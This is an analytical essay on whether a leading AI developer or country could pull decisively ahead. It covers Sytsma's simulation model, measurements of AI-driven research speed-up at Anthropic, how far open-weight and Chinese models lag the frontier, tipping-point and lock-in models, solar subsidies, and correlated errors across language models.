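Suppose λx = −0.1, λh = −0.2 and β = 0.5. If μ = 0.02, which means spending roughly an extra 2% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, the left side is 0.010 and the right side is 0.018, so the follower catches up. If μ = 0.1, or about 10% of GDP, the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.01, so the gap widens. A hardware shortage therefore protects the leader, rather than holding it back, if the leader can afford to build enough hardware to escape the shortage and the follower can't.

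If λx is positive, better AI directly speeds up the development of better AI, so the technology lead grows even if both loops are weak. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, though it would be slow at low values of λx.

### What happened in 4,000 simulations?

Nobody knows the values of most of these constants, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every constant independently and uniformly from its range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months before fading, and investment was fast in half the runs and slow in the rest.

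The leader and follower converged in about 21% of the runs. In about 51%, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. In the remaining 28%, the feedback was strong enough to widen the lead, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. These runs count as decisive economic advantages under Sytsma's definition, although many people would not call a 30% difference decisive.

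A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. With fast investment, the share of runs with a 100-fold gap rose from 46% after a three-month head start to 62% after a two-year one, while the share that converged stayed at around 20%. A three-month lead was enough to start the divergence when the feedback was stronger than diffusion, but even a two-year lead faded when it was weaker.

Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had self-improving technology. Sytsma attributes 80 of the other 82 to reinvestment in hardware and only 2 to the development flywheel. The flywheel was rare because growing deployment usually ran short of hardware, and the reinvestment loop then took over. Sytsma reports a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-improving technology and 14.5 years without it.

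Sytsma then tested whether the follower could stop the leader by acting when the income gap reached fivefold. One policy, full-stack denial, slowed the leader's research and its access to hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, limited where the leader could sell its AI and how much it learned from deployment. The table gives the percentage of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented:

| Policy | With self-improving technology | Without it |
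|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Where strong denial failed to prevent the 100-fold gap, it delayed it by an average of 1.3 years with self-improving technology and 6.9 years without. Strong denial worked better if the follower acted while the gap was still small, preventing the 100-fold gap in about a quarter of the cases with self-improving technology. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than strength. That seems too general, since in the cases without self-improving technology, strong denial at a fivefold gap prevented the 100-fold gap three times as often as weak denial at the same point.

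The follower may not be able to carry out such policies anyway. It would have to restrict the leader's supply of chips when its own income was already only a fifth of the leader's. That would be realistic only if the follower, or a friendly country, controlled something the leader couldn't replace, as the Netherlands does with lithography machines. Under today's American export controls, the leader is restricting a follower.

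### How much did the assumptions decide?

Sytsma drew λx from the range −0.30 to 0.50. About 62.5% of that range is above zero, so about that share of the runs had self-improving technology by assumption, and all of those runs were bound to diverge. The shares of runs that reached each outcome therefore reflect the ranges Sytsma chose, not how likely each outcome is.

The results are more useful when split by this assumption. Around 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them (about 78%) reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, only 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress will be self-reinforcing in this sense should expect a 100-fold gap in about 13% of cases, rising to about 42% for someone who thinks the chance is 50%. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI speeds up its own development, and those measurements will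 be a better guide to the danger than the 51% figure.

The top of the range for λx is also weakly justified. Sytsma starts from an estimate that software progress adds about 1.4 logarithmic points a year, and assumes that automated research makes it four times as fast for the leader alone, which gives the leader an extra 3 × 1.4 points a year. Half of software progress counts towards technology quality, and a quarter of the speed-up remains after diffusion, so the result is 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 ≈ 0.5. But this is the number of points the gap would widen by each year, whereas λx is the rate at which the gap compounds. The two are equal only when the gap is one logarithmic point, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

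Within a decade, a lead that compounds becomes enormously larger than one that grows by a constant amount each year. The gap here is the natural log of the ratio between the leader's technology and the follower's, so a leader that starts 65% ahead has a gap of about 0.5. If the gap widens by 0.5 a year, the leader's technology is about 245 times as good as the follower's after ten years, which is already extreme. If the gap instead compounds continuously at 50% a year, the leader's technology is more than 10^32 times as good, which is impossible.

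Sytsma accepts that the constants would probably change as the gap grew. For example, followers might find more to copy when they were further behind, in which case the gap would become large but not grow forever. Even a modest effect of this kind can stop the growth. Suppose the gap grows by 10% a year at first, but diffusion also removes 5% of the square of the gap each year. Growth then stops at a gap of 2, when the leader has about seven times as much as the follower, so the lead never reaches 100-fold.

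The size of the policies may also explain why denial did so badly against self-improving technology. Strong denial lowered λx by 0.06, which makes a positive λx negative only if it started below 0.06. That covers 12% of the positive range, and the policy prevented 11.5% of the cases. The match may be partly a coincidence, because denial changed other constants too, but it suggests that the result reflects how strong Sytsma made the policy more than what a determined follower could achieve.

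Some of the other ranges also favour divergence. With λx at −0.30, the fastest diffusion the model allows, a technology gap takes 2.3 years to halve, but DeepSeek released R1 only about four months after OpenAI announced o1. The ranges for β and ρ have no empirical basis, as Sytsma acknowledges, and their midpoints are high. With β at 0.5, a leader that deployed 2.7 times as much AI as the follower, and had the hardware to run it, would improve its technology by 65% a year relative to the follower just by learning from use.

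For deployment, Sytsma relied partly on smartphones, which took four years to spread from 10% to 50% of users. AI might spread faster or slower. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to transform economies. The ChatGPT figure counts people who tried a product, whereas the deployment gap is supposed to measure something closer to economic transformation.

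The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely. According to the White House, most economic forecasts assume only partial replacement and estimate that AI will raise GDP by anywhere from about 1% to more than 45%, usually over about ten years. In one older model that the White House cites, the economy would grow by 45% a year if AI could do every human task.

Sytsma tried a version in which AI and people were imperfect substitutes and found that this could widen or narrow the income gap, depending on how much AI the two economies already used. That version still lets output rise without limit as AI is added. If only people could do some essential tasks, the number of available people would limit how much output extra AI could add. The follower would then have a much better chance of catching up.

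The model has only two economies, so it leaves out allies and third countries. Davidson's trade argument shows why this matters, since a follower with a quarter of world output could join others that together had half. The two economies also don't trade goods, so the leader's customers never share in its gains. On the other hand, the model leaves out wars, sabotage and AI that escapes human control, any of which could end a competition long before economic forces decided it.

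Finally, Sytsma gives the same country the head start in technology, deployment and hardware, but Ding's history and Microsoft's adoption ranking suggest that different countries may lead in invention and in use. In the earlier example with β and ρ at 0.3 and both λs at −0.2, the country that is ahead when the technology and deployment gaps are added together eventually pulls ahead in both. A country that was behind by 0.5 in technology but ahead by 0.6 in deployment would eventually lead in technology too, provided it had enough hardware.

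## Are the leaders pulling away from their rivals?

Sytsma's model assumes that automated research speeds up only the leader. By late 2026, outsiders had begun to measure that speed-up at Anthropic, and several groups were estimating how many months other models lagged behind the leading ones. The two kinds of evidence seem to conflict. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, yet the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public model from any company.

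### Anthropic's speed-up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It had staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

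The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In other words, the company made as much progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025, as Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

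Outsiders can't see some of this progress. METR's data included three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue that, as Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

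METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, so without AI's help the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 2. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait just as long for chips to run the experiment.

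The doubling is far from certain. The result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration is a return to normal. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how much it supports the conclusion.

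### Are rivals speeding up too?

Faster progress at one company increases its lead only if its rivals don't speed up as well. Suppose companies A and B both improve by 10 points a year on some index, and A is 5 points ahead, which is a lead of six months. A then doubles its pace. What happens to the lead over the next year depends on B:

| What B does | A's lead in points after a year | A's lead in months |
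|---|---|---|
| Keeps its old pace | 15 | 9 |
| Doubles its pace six months after A | 10 | 6 |
| Doubles its pace at the same time as A | 5 | 3 |

We can't tell from METR's report on Anthropic which of these cases is true. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers (also noted in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but that figure doesn't show that the rivals sped up by 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

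There is more public evidence about OpenAI than about any other rival. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's aim of safely building an automated AI researcher. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that in September, AI agents did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. That figure measures how much AI the company uses and doesn't show how much faster its research goes.

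The gain in speed depends on how much of the work agents can take over. If agents instantly complete a quarter of a company's research tasks without help, and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.3 times as fast. If the agents' share doubles to a half, research goes twice as fast as without agents, but only 50% faster than before the doubling. The real effect could be smaller, because agents take time and people have to check their results. It could also be larger, because agents help with tasks they can't finish alone. OpenAI and METR measured different things, so their figures can't be used to tell which company is speeding up more. But OpenAI's heavy use of agents makes it unlikely that only Anthropic is speeding up.

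Rivals clearly shared in an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index, whichever company held it, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models that reason before answering and with greater use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its score. OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model in September 2024, but other companies soon benefited from the same advances.

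Anthropic evidently thinks that its current methods could spread too. It said it made the redactions to avoid speeding up other developers, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If the speed-up depended mainly on having Anthropic's models or chips, describing the methods would not help a rival much.

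### How many months behind are the followers?

Researchers measure a follower's lag from the first date on which a leader's public model scored at least as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's developer released the weights on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag was 93 days.

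Neither model had changed in the meantime. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model, then drops. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind on the day it comes out, the lag rises from two months to six between releases and averages four. Estimates can therefore differ just because researchers made them at different points in the cycle.

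Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind at its release in December 2026. These lags show no clear trend, and a single release can change the apparent gap substantially. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb calculates a record lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3, which came out in December 2024, less than a month before R1.

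Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have been four months behind the frontier on average since January 2026. They seem to be further behind in cybersecurity. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months.

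A model's lag behind the leaders offers little protection when a fixed level of skill is enough to do harm. Epoch AI also found that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Better closed models existed, but that didn't make the attacks less effective against users still waiting for it.

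### How far behind is China?

Kimi K3.1 Pro is both the leading Chinese model and the leading open-weight model, so Raschka's 93 days is also an estimate of how far China's public models are behind America's. Among open-weight models, China is ahead. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on the same date, about three months behind Kimi.

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* is more pessimistic about China, suggesting its lag could grow to nine months. Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have made their models harder to copy. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65; models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored in between. The nine-month figure is a projection that depends on these restrictions working, so it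 shouldn't replace the three-month estimate of where public models stand now.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open-weight model only three points behind the closed leader on the same index on September 1. The gap was 18 points about three months later, but Artificial Analysis had changed the index in between, adding tests on which Chinese models do worse, such as how often a model makes things up. The timing of Mozilla's comparison also favored the open model, because it used Claude Fable 5 and, by Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 that same day. On Raschka's measure, which keeps one scale throughout, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a lag of 64 days at release, compared with 95 days for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

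### When the same lag means a bigger gap

A constant lag in months becomes a larger gap in capability when everyone speeds up. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That implies progress of 2 points a month. If leaders and followers both doubled their pace to 4 points a month, the same four-month lag would be a gap of 16 points.

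The effect is easier to picture with the length of the tasks that a model can complete half of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind on this measure and that the task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The leader's tasks are therefore longer by a factor of:

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

When the leader can handle 12-hour tasks, a follower 4.4 months behind can handle tasks of about seven hours. If the doubling time for task length fell by half, to 2.75 months, the leader could handle tasks 2^(4.4/2.75) ≈ 3 times as long as the follower could. The follower would then manage only four-hour tasks when the leader reached 12 hours, although the lag would still be 4.4 months.

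If the leader closed down, the lag in months would be roughly how long the world had to wait for someone else to supply the same capability. In a direct contest, such as one country's AI attacking networks that another country's AI defends, the difference in capability at that moment matters more. Faster progress could therefore make leading companies both easier to replace and more dangerous to fight.

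### Why followers may look closer than they are

Raschka compares models by the dates they became publicly available, and notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader keeps each model to itself for three months and a follower releases its models at once, a public lag of three months means the follower is actually six months behind. Followers have unreleased models too, so the actual lag could be closer to the public one. But a leader that uses its best model for research has more to gain by holding it back.

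Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once scores approach 100%. If the leader scores 98% and the follower scores 96%, the leader might be slightly better, or it might be able to solve much harder problems that the test doesn't include. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way, which could hide part of the company's acceleration and part of its lead. Researchers can switch to harder tests, but then the gaps on the old and new tests are difficult to compare. SemiAnalysis deals with this by dividing the history of open-weight models into eras. For mid-2023, when Meta's Llama 2 became the first open-weight model to approach the frontier, it uses four benchmarks that helped define the best models of the time.

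Some followers may have tuned their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on nine benchmarks with public data and eight with private data. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Developers can train on public questions, or very similar ones, without improving the model as much at other tasks. The private tests may also have differed in other ways, such as covering more unusual skills, and the comparison predates the 2026 models. If a similar four-month correction applied today, Raschka's three-month gap would become about seven months.

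A follower can stay close to a leader through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of a better one. The follower's model really does gain the skills, so the measured lag is accurate, but keeping the lag that short depends on continued access to the leader's model. Tom's Hardware reports a widespread belief that Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, which several of them deny. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. Developers also increasingly hide their models' reasoning, which is reportedly a problem for DeepSeek.

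It is also risky to extrapolate from a follower's rapid progress when that progress depends on the leader. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months and then overtake closed ones. But a developer that has been copying would run out of things to copy as it caught up, and would have to start making discoveries itself.

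A lead of a few months can be profitable even if it never grows. The newsletter Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, while open-weight models make existing tasks much cheaper. The leader can charge a high price for each new task until a follower can do it, then move on to the next. That income pays for more research, which helps the leader stay in front. This only works while customers keep finding new tasks worth paying for.

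### Who has led since 2022?

OpenAI was the clear leader after it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its GPT-4 stayed in front for about a year from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus then overtook it in March 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands often. Epoch AI lists the best models on its index that don't reason before answering:

| Model | Company | Release | Score | Days until another company beat it |
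|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | 128.8 | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 130.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (updated) | Google | September 24, 2024 | 132.7 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | Anthropic | October 22, 2024 | 134.3 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google | December 11, 2024 | 135.2 | 78 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took the lead on February 27, 2025. This was the fifth time in 290 days that the top position changed company, an average of once every 58 days. Some of these changes may not have been real, because the scores often differ by less than their margins of error. The list also leaves out reasoning models. If it included them, OpenAI would have led for much of the period because of o1.

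The lead can change often even if no company is improving faster than the others. Suppose three equally good companies each release a model every six months, with releases two months apart. Each new model is the best in the world for two months, until the next company releases one. The 58-day average is close to that pattern, which suggests that the three companies were roughly level and that their release dates determined which one led at any moment.

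The last column of the table is a rough version of the replacement test. If Anthropic had never released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another company's model of the same kind would have matched it about three months later. For the other models, the delay would have been one to two and a half months. These estimates assume competitors would have released the same models on the same dates, but they might have taken longer without a rival to beat or learn from.

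Anthropic may have held the lead more firmly in 2026. In Raschka's data, it was the first to reach 323 points in June and 337 in September, and it led again in December with 368. Three dates are too few to show that it led throughout, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of Fable 5.1. Anthropic's December lead was also narrow, since Fable 5.2 tied with its rivals except at its most expensive setting. Mowshowitz adds that in OpenAI's own benchmark graphs, which the company had reason to select carefully, OpenAI's models mostly matched the top scores of Anthropic's at a much lower price. If Anthropic's research were speeding up and its rivals' were not, the ties should soon disappear and the lead should stop changing hands.

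Turnover in the lead is evidence against lasting dominance by one company, but not by a small group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for every change in the table, and Interconnects counts only four substantial providers of closed models. If those three companies had stopped in 2024, the world would have had to wait for Meta or a Chinese developer. Llama 3.1 and R1 were only 71 and 130 days behind, but the delay would probably have been longer because their developers would have had no leaders to learn from.

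## Can a single deployment change the course of AI?

A product can matter even if the company behind it doesn't have a large lead, because it may change what competitors, investors or governments do next. The effect is largest near a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a small further change sets off a large, self-sustaining one. Two simple models, one from sociology and one from economics, show how this can happen.

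### A crowd and a queue of customers

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square who might start a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, so the person with threshold 1 joins in. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

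If the person with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would probably describe one as a mob and the other as peaceful citizens watching a troublemaker.

For any crowd, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is at most x, and r(t) the share rioting at time t. Then:

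r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The riot stops growing when r = F(r). Knowing the average threshold is not enough to predict where that happens. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, the riot stops at five or six people, but if the standard deviation is 12.3, it grows until nearly everyone has joined.

This sensitivity comes partly from assuming that people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to small differences between crowds. Suppose each of the 99 bystanders in the stalled riot has a 1% chance per minute of joining regardless of their threshold. There is a 63% chance that at least one joins in the first minute, and a second rioter is enough to restart the chain, so the gap in thresholds delays the riot by a minute or two instead of stopping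 it.

The economic model concerns products that improve as more people use them. In Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, customers choose between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Suppose a lead of ten customers makes a technology good enough to outweigh these preferences. Until then, each customer picks their favourite, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. Once either technology is ten ahead, every later customer chooses it. This is lock-in, and it takes 100 customers on average. If A's current lead is x, its chance of winning is:

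(x + 10)/20

With no lead, A has a 50% chance of winning. One early product that brought it five extra customers would raise that to 75%, and one that brought ten would make A the winner immediately, even if B would have been better in the long run. An earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), compares this to an island where drivers have not yet agreed which side of the road to use, and a dog running into the road at the right moment might settle the choice permanently.

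Early accidents stop mattering if technologies become less attractive as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for instance, gets more expensive once builders have used the best sites for dams. The leading technology then loses customers to its rival, and market shares settle at the same level no matter what happened early on.

AI has both increasing and diminishing returns to adoption. More customers bring a developer more revenue and experience, which help it improve its models. But when computing power is scarce, a popular model may become slow or its developer may have to ration it, which sends customers elsewhere. AI also differs from Arthur's model, in which customers choose once and never switch, and nobody owns the technologies or sets their prices. An AI developer that falls behind can cut its prices to win customers back. Lock-in is more likely where customers have built a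 model into their own products than in the market for models as a whole, because those models are the hardest to replace.

### Is a quarter of the population enough?

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) produced tipping points in real groups of people in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They divided 194 volunteers into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both of them a face. The pair earned money if they gave the face the same name and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, whatever their partners did.

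In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, an average of 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end. In the five groups where confederates made up 25% to 31%, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The experiment does not show that an AI product takes over once it has a quarter of the market. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to another except that their partner might use it, whereas people mostly choose an AI model because it is good or cheap, and they can use two at once. Everybody in the experiment also had equal influence, while a few large firms account for much of the spending on AI. Even for naming faces, the threshold depended on how many past rounds people took into account, and Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not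 a universal value. They tested nothing between 21% and 25%, so the exact threshold is uncertain even in their experiment.

The experiment is more relevant to conventions, such as the format in which AI agents from different companies exchange messages. Most of the benefit of a convention comes from matching other people, and a committed minority might change what everyone uses.

### ChatGPT and R1

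OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, reportedly worth $10 billion. Google announced its chatbot Bard on February 6, Anthropic released Claude on March 14, and the Chinese company Baidu presented Ernie Bot two days later. On March 1 OpenAI began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT at a tenth of the price of its earlier GPT-3.5 models. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $15 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion in the next.

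Much of this would probably have happened without ChatGPT, because several companies already had the technology. Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 and chosen not to release it. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August. Most of these companies were unwilling to go first. Google worried about its reputation, and Meta had withdrawn its science model Galactica in November 2022 after three days of criticism.

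They were in a similar position to the people in Granovetter's square, so how long the delay would have been without ChatGPT depends on how likely one of them was to go first. If five companies each had a 5% chance per month of releasing a similar chatbot anyway, the average wait would have been 4.4 months. With a 1% chance each, it would have been about 20 months. Nobody knows the true figure, but a range from a few months to two years seems reasonable. ChatGPT probably brought the boom forward by that much, but it is much harder to argue that there would have been no boom without it.

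ChatGPT may have had a more lasting effect on who leads the consumer market. In early 2026, Claude had a tiny share of chatbot traffic even though Anthropic's models were among the best available. ChatGPT's early lead could explain this if it locked in users' habits and a brand name, but Anthropic's focus on business customers may also explain it.

The second candidate is R1, the open-weight reasoning model that DeepSeek released on January 20, 2025. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A week later, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value, almost $600 billion, in one day as investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips.

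Despite the crash, Alphabet and Amazon both announced within two weeks that they would spend much more on data centres and other capital projects in 2025 than in 2024. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the end of June. On January 31 OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost $4.40 per million tokens of output and was also available to free ChatGPT users. OpenAI had said in December that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January, so R1 didn't cause the launch, though it may have influenced the price and the decision to include free users.

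R1 also had close substitutes. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the day R1 came out. Alibaba released an open-weight preview of its reasoning model QwQ in November 2024 and a much better version in March 2025. Without R1, the world would probably still have had a cheap open-weight reasoning model within two or three months.

The panic is harder to explain by what R1 could do. DeepSeek had published the surprisingly low training cost of its earlier V3 model in December, and the markets hardly reacted. They fell a month later, after DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded in the United States. A similar model from Alibaba might have had the same technical effect but attracted far less attention. The size of the reaction to a product may be harder to forecast than its arrival.

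### How solar panels became cheap

Solar power provides a better test of whether one actor can change a technology worldwide, because economists have decades of data on costs, sales and subsidies. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) estimates that a solar panel cost $29.07 per watt of capacity in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, all in 2015 dollars. According to MIT News, Trancik attributes about 60% of the overall decline to policies that stimulated the market. These policies encouraged companies to do research and build larger factories.

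Germany is the country people most often credit for the fall in solar panel prices, but its policy can only have influenced the later part of that fall. In 2000 it began to guarantee high prices for solar electricity for 20 years. By 2001, panels were already seven times cheaper than in 1980.

*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2022) models competition between 15 large solar panel manufacturers from 2010 to 2015, when panel prices fell by 75%. It estimates how buyers responded to subsidies and how much manufacturers invested in making panels that convert more sunlight into electricity. Without any country's subsidies, buyers would have installed 51% less solar capacity, even if panels had become cheaper at the same rate. German subsidies account for about a quarter of that difference, or 12% of world installations, and Japanese subsidies account for about the same.

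German subsidies also gave solar manufacturers a reason to innovate. Because these companies sold panels worldwide, the policy changed the technology for other countries too, and 86% of the additional installations that resulted from this innovation were outside Germany.

The size of this effect is much less certain. Gerarden estimates that removing all subsidies reduces installations by 51% if innovation is unaffected. If innovation also slows, installations fall by 78%, and prices fall only about a third as far. But better conversion of sunlight explains just 3% to 32% of the fall in production costs. To get the larger effects, Gerarden assumes that subsidies reduced all other costs in the same proportion, and calls the result somewhat speculative. Under a more cautious assumption, allowing for innovation raises the estimated economic benefit of the subsidies by only 4%.

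Chinese policy seems to have mattered at least as much as German policy. *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese cities that introduced solar subsidies with cities that had been growing in the same way but didn't. Patenting rose by 64% in the subsidised cities, and the gains lasted. Some of this growth came at the expense of other cities, but those cities also learned from the subsidised firms. In a model of the whole industry that includes both effects, the subsidies explained 40–50% of the change in prices, innovation and revenue between 2004 and 2020.

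These percentages cover different periods, but adding them up would be wrong even if they covered the same one. Suppose prices fall by 50% when Germany subsidises buyers and China subsidises factories, by 10% when only one of them does, and not at all when neither does. Removing either country's policy eliminates 80% of the decline, so each can claim 80% of the credit. Both countries are pivotal in this example because each one's contribution depends on the other's.

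Gerarden's model also holds other countries' subsidies fixed when it removes Germany's. Japan or the United States might have spent more if Germany had spent less, or might never have started without a German example to follow. The estimates are therefore a better measure of how much Germany contributed than of how much other countries would have done in its place.

The solar subsidies worked by giving manufacturers many years of reliable demand. A single AI product can have a similar effect if it convinces investors that customers will keep paying, and this is the strongest argument for ChatGPT's importance. R1 did little to change the demand for chips, so its effect on investment was brief.

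### When the same mistake happens everywhere

A deployment could also change the course of AI by failing. If thousands of organisations use one model, a bad update can harm all of them on the same day. Using several companies' models protects against this, but less so if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. In one set of 71 models, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same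 wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models gave the right answer, but a majority vote was right only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%).

Part of this agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models work independently, and each fails 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model fails 30% of all questions, and both fail on 13%. If every question were equally hard, with the same 30% failure rate, both would fail on only 9%. The overlap is larger here because both models' failures are concentrated in the hard half.

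In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kind of data, allowing for how hard each question was. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they also found that this method can hide real similarity. If all the models in a dataset share a blind spot, the questions it affects just look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared unrelated, and the similarity emerged only after they added models from other companies.

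The reason two models fail together matters to an organisation that relies on AI mainly when it is deciding what to do about the failures. A second supplier can't help much with a question that is hard for every model, and human experts may find it hard too. If the models share a blind spot that people don't have, human checks would help much more.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) examined how shared behaviour could affect a financial market. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how similarly the models behaved after allowing for the gap between an asset's price and its true value. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike, and whether a pair came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over even an unlimited number of such models would remove only about half of the variance in the behaviour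 that this gap didn't explain. However, the 21 pairs came from only seven models, so one unusual model could affect six of the pairwise results.

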